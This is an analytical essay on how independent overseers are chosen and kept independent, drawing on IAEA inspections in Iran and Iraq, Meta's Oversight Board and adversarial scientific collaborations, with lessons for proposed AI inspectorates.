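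Neither Iran nor the IAEA published the names of the inspectors Iran removed. An AFP report on SpaceWar quotes a diplomatic source who counted eight top inspectors, including French and German nationals. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, replied that Iran had accepted 120 inspectors and had the right to accept or reject any of them, according to Iran International. If both figures are right, Iran had removed about one in sixteen of its designated inspectors. That small share could still have included most of the IAEA's enrichment experts, as Reuters reported the following year in *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock*, carried by Kayhan Life.

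Iran barely argued that these inspectors had done anything wrong. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the withdrawals a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Eslami said in October that Iran had taken the inspectors off the list because they came from three European countries that had behaved harshly.

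The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) records that Grossi called this reasoning "extreme and unjustified" because it would make an inspector's access depend on what other people from the same country said about Iran. It also gives governments a reason to keep quiet if they want their nationals to stay on the team.

On 31 October Grossi wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which is the test in paragraph 9. Eslami answered that this claim "is not compelling and lacks any legal basis", but said he was looking for ways to address Grossi's request. The legal question could have gone to arbitrators. The two men argued by letter instead, and the Board took no action at its November meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

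On 5 June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board asked Iran to reverse them. Eslami refused the next day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. This was a small concession after 14 months, and Iran, rather than the agency, would still decide which experts could return.

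By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. The remaining inspectors could evidently still do the accounting, but these figures don't show whether the missing specialists would have noticed something else.

### Inspections since the bombing of Iran

A larger conflict soon overshadowed the dispute over eight people. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi maintained that Iran had no right to suspend the agreement under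 any circumstances.

Inspectors returned for a while. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November, Grossi told the Board that Iran had given access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. The Board then passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

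The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again halted its work. In June 2026, inspectors visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, three of them reactor units at Bushehr, and says the agency had no access to the other 19 during that period. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

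Little has changed since then. Inspectors went back to Bushehr in September, but the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran would not discuss resuming other inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant near Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day the bombing began.

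At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They may be right about the technical reasons, but one of the four had bombed the sites and would be among the governments judging the inspectors' findings. Iran's fear that those findings could help someone choose targets is self-serving but not absurd.

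No designation rule could have prevented this, because a government that controls its borders can always stop admitting inspectors. A right to refuse individuals matters only while the government is letting inspectors in.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in Iraq

Iraq had no right to refuse individual inspectors. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed specialists immediately and had little money. Governments lent it weapons experts and mostly kept paying their salaries.

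UNSCOM's inspectors were probably the best people available, since almost everyone who knows how to take apart a nerve-gas shell has worked for a government. They supervised the destruction of huge stocks of chemical weapons. In 1995 they got Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons, after tracing suspicious imports of material for growing bacteria.

But an expert on loan has two employers. Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units it suspected of moving them. It relied on help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. Some of the same units guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the US government wanted to overthrow, so the recordings were also useful for reasons unrelated to disarmament. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment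 in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling UNSCOM.

Iraq had complained for years about spies among UNSCOM's inspectors. It was partly right, but the complaint was easy to dismiss as an excuse because Iraq was also obstructing the inspections. In the autumn of 1997 it expelled the American inspectors. In January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, in which nine of the sixteen members were American and five were British. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let it back in.

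A year later the Security Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors were to be UN employees, forbidden to take instructions from any government, and the chairman had to recruit them from as many countries as possible. Iraq paid for the inspections through a 0.8% share of its oil revenue, which it could not withhold because the UN controlled that revenue.

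Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, first proposed Rolf Ekéus, the Swede who had run UNSCOM until 1997, as chairman of UNMOVIC. Russia, France and China objected, and the Security Council settled on another Swede, Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA for 16 years. Iraq had no formal say in the choice. In November 2002 the Council confirmed that UNMOVIC and the IAEA would choose the members of their own teams.

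The new staffing rules made UNMOVIC more independent of the intelligence services. Blix accepted their tips but gave them no information in return. Between November 2002 and March 2003, his inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites without a scandal like UNSCOM's. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although Blix said that Iraq had left important questions unanswered. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

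This independence left UNMOVIC with less experienced staff. Many of UNSCOM's specialists had careers in government laboratories and armed forces, and former inspectors complained that UNMOVIC passed over people who knew Iraq well. Blix had to train newcomers, some of whom had never conducted an inspection. He also depended on governments for intelligence, and governments tend to share less with an organisation whose staff they don't control.

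UNMOVIC's independence did not win the trust of the United States, though it had replaced UNSCOM, which had lost Iraq's trust. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to look into Blix's record at the IAEA before the inspections started, and the United States invaded days after the inspectors left. It is also hard to say how much the new staffing improved Iraq's cooperation, because the American army on its border gave Iraq a more pressing reason to cooperate.

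### Who would work for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). This international authority could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and test whether developers were meeting safety standards. They did not discuss who the inspectors would be. The United Nations already has an AI panel, but its scientists assess research rather than inspect companies.

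Robert Trager and colleagues proposed instead, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), that an international body certify countries and each country's own regulator inspect its developers. This would need far fewer international staff and would avoid giving foreign inspectors access to companies' secrets. But American and Chinese regulators would each be judging their own country's companies, so neither government would be very reassured by the other's inspections. The arrangement also wouldn't help domestic critics who thought their regulator had been captured by industry.

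If international inspectors do visit AI developers, UNSCOM's history is a good argument for giving them permanent jobs and paying them from a common fund, rather than borrowing them from the companies and the few government institutes where the experts work. The incentive to spy would be at least as strong as it was in Iraq, because an engineer on loan from one developer would learn a rival's methods, and one on loan from the US or Chinese government would see technology that both governments consider vital to their security.

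A company needs less power to refuse inspectors than a state does. OpenAI approves each member of its assessors' teams, which is understandable when it has invited them in. Under a treaty, a developer could object to an inspector who owned shares in a competitor or had recently worked for one. The head of the inspectorate could decide whether the objection was fair, so that the developer could not remove an inspector for doing the job well.

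States would want more than that. The United States and China would probably each refuse to sign without the right to reject the other's citizens. The Iranian case suggests a way to limit the damage from such refusals. A state could refuse anyone, but an inspector already at work would stay until the state had accepted a replacement with the same specialism. Under such a rule, Iran could have barred French and German centrifuge experts only by accepting other centrifuge experts in their place.

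The Additional Protocol also lets states limit what inspectors see, to protect trade secrets and information that could help others build weapons, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. Similar limits could help with AI, because a developer that can keep its most valuable training methods from an inspector has less reason to worry about that inspector's nationality.

Finding AI inspectors would be harder than writing these rules. The IAEA can recruit from power companies, regulators, universities and research reactors in dozens of countries, and many of its candidates have never worked on weapons. The few companies that train frontier AI models are nearly all American or Chinese. If each country barred the other's citizens, the inspectorate would lose many of its candidates for inspecting the two countries where inspections mattered most. UN salaries are also far below what those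 companies pay.

Some of the work would not need such rare people. Data-centre engineers and accountants could check how many chips a company has, whether seals on the equipment are intact and whether its records of computing use are consistent. This is close to what most nuclear inspectors do, and thousands of people without ties to a frontier developer could learn it. But it takes a specialist to judge whether a training run has produced a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed. Only a few hundred people in the world may be able to do this well, and a government with something to hide would refuse them first.

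An inspectorate could train some of its own inspectors. It would have to offer them long careers, because an AI inspector who left after seven years, the usual approximate limit for professional staff at the IAEA, would most likely go to work for a company they had inspected. Training can start before anyone has agreed to inspections. UNMOVIC ran its first course in the summer of 2000, more than two years before Iraq let its inspectors in.

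## How Facebook's Oversight Board was chosen

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for an agency that the inspected country doesn't control, the Oversight Board was founded by the company it judges. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, set up the board to review its decisions about which posts to allow, and tried to make it independent enough for people to trust. The board took its first cases in December 2020 and has since published more than 200 decisions.

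### Which decisions bind the company

After exhausting Meta's own appeals, people can appeal to the board if Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (2025) lists some of the board's early questions, including whether a woman's nipple may appear on Facebook and whether a user may quote Goebbels to make a point about fascism in America.

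Five members decide a standard case. Staff assign them at random as far as availability allows, and at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling, unless that could break the law. Meta may check a decision for users' personal information before publication, but it can't edit anything else. That is a stronger guarantee than Anthropic or OpenAI has given its evaluators.

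The board's decision binds Meta only on the post under review. Anything the board says about the rule applied to that post is advice, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. Meta also decides whether it has the capacity to apply the decision to identical posts.

A Cambodian case from 2023 shows the difference between the board's orders and its advice. Meta had left up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with beatings. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and advised it to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

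The board has no authority over WhatsApp, Messenger or Marketplace unless Meta decides otherwise, and users cannot appeal to it about advertisements or how Meta ranks what they see. Meta can refuse the board's requests for information on several grounds, including that the board doesn't reasonably need it. Meta also writes the content policies that the board applies, although members also rely on international human rights law.

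### How Facebook picked the first members

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, suggested a kind of supreme court to Facebook's executives in January 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the plan that November. The company let another law professor, Kate Klonick, watch its staff design the board. In *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), based on hundreds of hours of interviews and observation, she concluded that the board had great potential to involve users in how platforms govern them, and to give them a right to some procedure when a company removes their posts.

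More than 650 people from 88 countries attended Facebook's workshops and round tables on the board, and others sent written comments. Facebook (2019) explained how the company used this feedback in writing the charter. The company had suggested up to 40 members. Some people thought this was too few for the number of cases, others thought it was too many to manage, and a few suggested 41 to avoid ties. Participants could influence the rules but had no vote on who would sit on the board.

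Under the charter, Facebook would choose a group of co-chairs, the co-chairs and Facebook would jointly choose the other members, and trustees would formally appoint them all. According to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020), the company chose four co-chairs and worked with them to select 16 more members. The co-chairs were Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark; Catalina Botero-Marino, a Colombian lawyer who had monitored free expression across the Americas; and two American law professors, Jamal Greene and Michael McConnell. McConnell is a conservative and a former federal judge.

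An arbitration lawyer would find this odd because Facebook, a party to every future dispute, had named the co-chairs and then helped them choose the other members, while the users on the other side chose none. Somebody had to choose the first members, but Facebook could have asked an outside appointing authority to do it.

Meta later left the selection process. In *Updates on Oversight Board Membership*, the Oversight Board announced that it alone would choose future members now that members were completing their first terms. A committee of members now reviews vacancies, takes suggestions from a public website and interviews candidates. The whole board then votes on each candidate, who needs a majority to join.

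Because the board chooses its own new members, Meta can't pick friendly replacements. But members will tend to choose people they get on with, and the members doing the choosing were themselves chosen by Facebook or by people Facebook had chosen. The bylaws limit how alike members can be by requiring them to come from seven regions of the world, but they don't require any member who thinks the board is a bad idea.

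### Trustees, removal and money

Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in all. They cannot be removed for their decisions about content, only for breaking a code of conduct that covers matters such as conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

Meta selects the trustees, who act as intermediaries between it and the board. There are three to six individual trustees, plus a trust company. The individual trustees also manage the company that employs the board's staff and signs its members' contracts. As managers, they can reject a candidate the board has voted for and remove a member for misconduct. Under the bylaws, the managers need the trustees' consent to remove anyone, but this safeguard is weaker because the managers are also the individual trustees.

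Facebook put an initial $130 million into the trust to cover six years, according to Lawfare. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. In *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*, the Oversight Board said that these gifts were irrevocable and that the trust could spend them only on the board. Meta therefore cannot take its money back after a ruling it dislikes. But it can give less next time, and under the bylaws, it will use the trust's reports on the board's effectiveness to decide how much to give.

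No one side can rewrite all the rules. The board can change its own membership rules by a two-thirds vote, with the managers' consent. Meta needs the managers' consent to change its own obligations, and two-thirds of the board must agree before Meta can remove any of the board's existing powers. These rules protect existing powers reasonably well, but the board cannot gain new ones without Meta's agreement.

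### What the critics attacked

When Facebook published the first 20 names, nearly every faction objected to someone on the list. American conservatives complained about Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor who had testified in favour of impeaching Donald Trump a few months earlier. Palestinian groups objected to Emi Palmor, who had run Israel's justice ministry while one of its units was asking platforms to take down Palestinian posts. Commentators in Egypt and the Gulf accused Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, of ties to the Muslim Brotherhood. Others noted that five of the 20 were American. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) puts the share of Facebook's users outside the United States at 95%.

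Attacks from all directions suggest that Facebook had not packed the board with one kind of person, though they don't prove that the board was balanced. Most factions could also find a member they respected.

Other critics cared more about the members' powers. In the Wired article *Facebook and the Folly of Self-Regulation* (2020), the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan argued that a board confined to individual posts would not address the company's larger problems. In July 2020 a coalition of American advocacy groups asked the board's American members to resign unless they got the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members*, 2020).

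That September the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and about two dozen other critics launched a pressure group called the "Real Facebook Oversight Board". They included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook. They were angry that the official board would do nothing before the American election in November. The rival board had no access to Facebook's records and no power over the company, and nobody had elected its members either. But it could comment on anything Facebook did, including things the official board wasn't allowed to judge.

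The complaints about individuals mostly faded, and Karlan left in 2021 to join the Justice Department, but the complaint about power lasted. In 2025 a coalition with more than 250 members called on the entire board to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition's letter argued that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight, an argument that did not depend on who the board's members were.

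### The record on individual cases

In January 2021, the board ruled against Facebook in four of its first five decisions. One concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer, which an automated system had removed for showing nipples. After the board took the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and criticised the lack of human review.

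In 2021 the board decided 20 cases and overturned Facebook in 14. That is weaker evidence of fearlessness than it seems, because the board picks its own cases from more than a million appeals a year and looks for ones where the company may have gone wrong. Meta also often concedes. It reviewed 130 posts that the board had shortlisted by the end of 2021 and admitted a mistake in 51. The board has since created a short procedure, the summary decision, for errors that Meta has already corrected. Each of these counts as a decision against the company, even though the two sides already agree.

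A better test came when Facebook suspended Trump's accounts indefinitely after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and asked the board to rule on the suspension. In May the board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but said that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and let Trump back in early 2023.

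The ruling was independent. Facebook had wanted someone else to make an unpopular decision, but the board sent part of it back to the company. The Real Facebook Oversight Board accused the official one of trying to have it both ways, while many Republicans were furious that the suspension stood. The case also showed the limits of what the board could find out. Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about how the platform's design had spread Trump's posts.

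Facebook also told the board, during the Trump case, that a special review system for prominent users affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system, known as cross-check, had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The board publicly criticized Facebook for not being fully forthcoming, and in 2022 it published a severe report on cross-check with 32 recommendations. Meta accepted 26 of them at least in part. The board did well once it knew what to ask, but it learned the scale of the problem from the Journal's reporting, which relied on a whistleblower.

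### How much of the advice Meta takes

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations in whole or in part.

I would treat the 75% adoption figure as a sign of a working relationship rather than a measure of the board's power. It combines full and partial adoption, and it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a new policy on deepfakes. A board that wants its advice taken also has a reason to recommend things Meta might accept. Still, some of the changes matter. For example, Meta changed how it labels AI-generated images and videos after the board criticised its old policy as incoherent.

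Meta can also avoid the board's advice by not asking for it. In 2022 it asked the board how to moderate posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then withdrew the request. The board said it was disappointed, but it could do little else.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. These were among the most important changes to content policy since the board's founding, and Meta had not consulted it. McConnell, still a co-chair, admitted that the revision of one standard "actually came as a surprise to us" (Fortune, 2025). In a statement a few days earlier, he and three colleagues had welcomed some of the aims of the changes and said they looked forward to working with Meta on them.

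The board became more critical after studying the new rules. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that in April the board said Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and urged the company to assess the possible harm. In one of the rulings it published at the same time, the board found that Meta should have removed three posts that encouraged violence during riots in Britain the previous summer. In another, most of the panel agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos that attacked transgender people's access to a bathroom and a sports event.

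Those rulings satisfied neither Meta's defenders nor its critics, which is good evidence that the members were thinking for themselves. But the rulings did not change the new policy. No trustee had interfered, no member had lost a seat, and the board was still being funded. Meta had made a kind of decision on which the board could only comment.

### Funding and scope in 2026

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts, and staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

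In May, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board had enough money to operate through 2028. Neither side disclosed the amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta's previous commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so it took in $30 million in less than two hours. Meta could easily have afforded the board, so the cuts look more like a judgement of the board's value to the company than a need to save money.

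The board's membership has also shrunk. It never reached 40 members and at one point settled on 26, which it considered enough to staff its panels. By July 2026 it had 20, the number it started with (Oversight Board, 2026).

The board's formal scope has widened a little. In June 2026 it raised due-process concerns about how Meta bans whole accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October Meta removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, along with content about Brazil's elections. Meta blamed technical glitches and critics suspected suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The board's co-chairs responded with a public statement, but Meta has to hand over information only for cases and formal opinions, so they could not use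 the statement to find out whether the glitches were real.

Meanwhile, the board has been seeking a role in AI. It already rules on AI-generated posts, and recently ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. In July it published research on whether leading AI models restrict free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described this as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. On 1 October the board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026), an open letter to the people building AI.

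Yoshino and Lemos have the most detailed proposal. They want AI companies to set up bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons, with irrevocable funding and members who can be removed only for cause. These bodies would control their own membership and judge companies by standards that the companies cannot change for convenience. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's trust for its secrecy. Their own board meets most of these conditions, but it also met them in January 2025, which is awkward for the proposal.

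Some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with the board, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. But Meta would have to approve changes to the board's legal documents, and as of the spring it had not done so. Meta readily agreed to such changes when the trust wanted to fund a separate body to settle disputes in Europe. AI is harder because Meta now competes with these companies, and board members have spent five years hearing confidential details of how Meta works. Meta's worry is reasonable, but the need for its approval shows that an arbiter's founder can decide whether anyone else may use it.

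### Earned legitimacy and the founder's control

The best argument for a company-founded board is that respected courts started the same way. Governments create courts and pay their judges, and people come to trust those courts after seeing them rule against the government and the government obey. The Oversight Board ruled against Facebook in its first week of decisions, and Meta does not appear to have openly defied a binding ruling since. The board's Trump decision also reads as clearly independent of the company.

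The comparison to a supreme court fails because obeying the board requires much less of Meta than obeying a court requires of a government. A government that loses in court may have to release a prisoner or abandon a law, while Meta usually has to restore or delete one post among billions. Meta can obey every ruling and still move the important decisions elsewhere, refer fewer cases, and let the board's budget shrink. It faced an open letter for doing this, whereas a government that treated its supreme court the same way would probably face a constitutional crisis.

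Good procedure may also earn only limited legitimacy. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, which favours something like the Oversight Board. But whether they agreed with a decision affected their view of its legitimacy more than who had made it. This is less encouraging than Tyler's findings about the Chicago courts. The participants were reacting to brief descriptions, though, and could not watch a panel build a record over several years.

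On balance, Facebook's control of the board seems to have mattered more than the board's decisions, and control of its scope more than control of its money. The members kept their independence and used it, but they lost influence when Meta stopped needing them. In 2018 Facebook was facing several scandals and wanted somebody credible to share the blame for hard choices about speech. By 2025 it wanted a better relationship with a president who disliked content moderation, and an independent board was little help with that. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* acknowledges that the board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". No other platform has set up anything similar.

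A company that wants its arbiter to last after it loses interest would have to give up more money and control at the start, while it still needs outside approval. A permanent board that spends $30 million a year would need an endowment of about $750 million, assuming the trust could safely spend 4% of its assets annually. The roughly $280 million from Meta's first two commitments could have supported a smaller board indefinitely, at about $11 million a year, without more money from Meta. Guaranteeing the board's scope is harder than funding it, because the company would have to agree in advance not to make certain kinds of decision until the board has heard the case. Meta never offered that, and such a rule would have had to cover decisions like its January 2025 changes.

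## How scientific opponents have agreed on an arbiter

Facebook's users had no say in who would judge their appeals, but scientists who disagree sometimes choose a judge together, using a method called adversarial collaboration. The opponents design an experiment jointly, state in advance what each possible result would mean, and, if they don't trust each other to run it, name an arbiter whom both accept. Unlike in commercial arbitration, no appointing authority chooses the arbiter if they can't agree. The method therefore works only when the opponents want an answer, or at least want to be seen as wanting one.

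### Kahneman's protocol

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, spent years promoting the method. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he argued for joint research as a substitute for the critiques, replies and rejoinders that social scientists usually exchange. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) adapted his protocol into eight suggestions in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

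The opponents first look for results that would change their minds at least a little, and each says how they would interpret a result that went against them. They accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. They also agree in advance to publish together and to meet deadlines, because delays tend to cause conflict.

Opponents who are friends can often manage without an arbiter, but the protocol suggests asking a trusted colleague to serve when the theoretical differences are deep or the two laboratories work very differently. The arbiter coordinates the project, settles disagreements, collects the data and records both sides' predictions so that nobody can misremember them. If the opponents still disagree at the end, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter holds them to an agreed length. The arbiter also has the casting vote on where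 to publish.

The arbiter's most important power is control of the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone and explain what happened, so neither side can suppress a bad result by withdrawing. Outside evaluators of AI companies have no such power. METR could report that Anthropic had cancelled its check on how the company divides its computing power, but not what the division was.

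Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. Four months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001), because the psychologist Edwin Locke had pointed out that he used much the same method in the 1980s with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham and Erez had got conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Working with Locke, they traced most of the conflict to a difference in their instructions, an unusually simple cause for a scientific dispute. Erez's experimenters had only told people their goals, while Latham's had also explained the reasons for them.

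### Kahneman, Hertwig and the Linda problem

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had told people about a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky called this mistake a conjunction error. They thought people made it because they judged probability by resemblance, and Linda sounded like a feminist.

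Other researchers found that the error disappeared when they asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, instead of how probable each description was. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the error came back if different people judged each description, so that nobody could compare the two.

Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, suspected that people took "and" to include members of either group, as in a party invitation to "friends and colleagues". Anyone who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give it a higher number than "bank tellers". Hertwig tested this on students in Munich, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active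 in the feminist movement".

Kahneman conceded that "and" could be ambiguous but didn't believe this explained his results. He thought the phrase "who are" revealed the correct answer. Hertwig therefore proposed a compromise, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Narrowing their dispute about human rationality to the effect of one extra verb probably made it much easier to agree on a test.

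Barbara Mellers, then at Ohio State University, served as arbiter and collected the data. Kahneman accepted her even though she had co-written a 1990 paper urging extreme caution about comparing the judgements of separate groups, the kind of comparison he relied on. Hertwig quoted that paper in his closing statement. Critics who would exclude any AI evaluator with known opinions are setting a stricter standard than Kahneman did.

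In the first experiment, each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description and how many were high school teachers, an unrelated "filler" category. Hertwig designed the second experiment, which had no filler. Kahneman designed the third, which had five fillers and an instruction to rank all the categories before estimating. The table gives the average estimates, and an error shows up as an average clearly higher than the one for bank tellers.

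| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, since "and are" produced as large an error as "and". Even "who are" produced an error, which neither man had expected. But a second character, James, a bohemian who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no error, and the team suspected that the filler had affected the results. When Hertwig removed it, the results matched his predictions. When Kahneman put in five fillers, the error returned with "and are", for James as well as Linda.

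Both men concluded that fillers encourage people to compare categories, which makes the error more likely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error. Kahneman called the result of Hertwig's experiment "a complete surprise" and accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. But he wrote that the other two experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out ambiguity.

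Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT, which catalogues replications, they found the error again with Linda but not with James, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation. This favours Kahneman on the original question, although his own account doesn't easily explain the result with James.

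### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate collaboration used the same method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

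In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for the project, held a workshop in Seattle with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of Tononi's theory. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Tononi suggested that three psychologists at the workshop, Liad Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, lead the project, as one of the three remembers it. Tononi's side had in effect nominated the arbiters, and the other side had accepted them. All three had a history of challenging theories of consciousness, which may have reassured Dehaene.

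The two camps and the project's leaders agreed on three predictions, what would count as passing or failing each, and how to interpret the outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* four months before the team announced its final results, though the team had already presented some early results at a conference.

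Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature. The teams studied 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for up to 1.5 seconds. Most lay in brain scanners or sat under magnetic sensors, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

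The paper describes the research teams as neutral between the theories. But the project's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, as the head of one of the sites that recorded from patients. Other people supervised the analysis of those recordings, so Boly had little opportunity to influence the result, but an opponent looking for bias could have pointed to her role.

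The first prediction was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. The researchers could tell from activity in either the front or the back of the brain whether someone was looking at a face or an object. They could use activity in the back to tell which way a face was turned, but could hardly do this with activity in the front, which was a problem for Dehaene's theory.

The second prediction was about timing. Tononi's side expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the image was shown, and some of it did. Dehaene's side expected a burst at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 electrodes at the front showed both.

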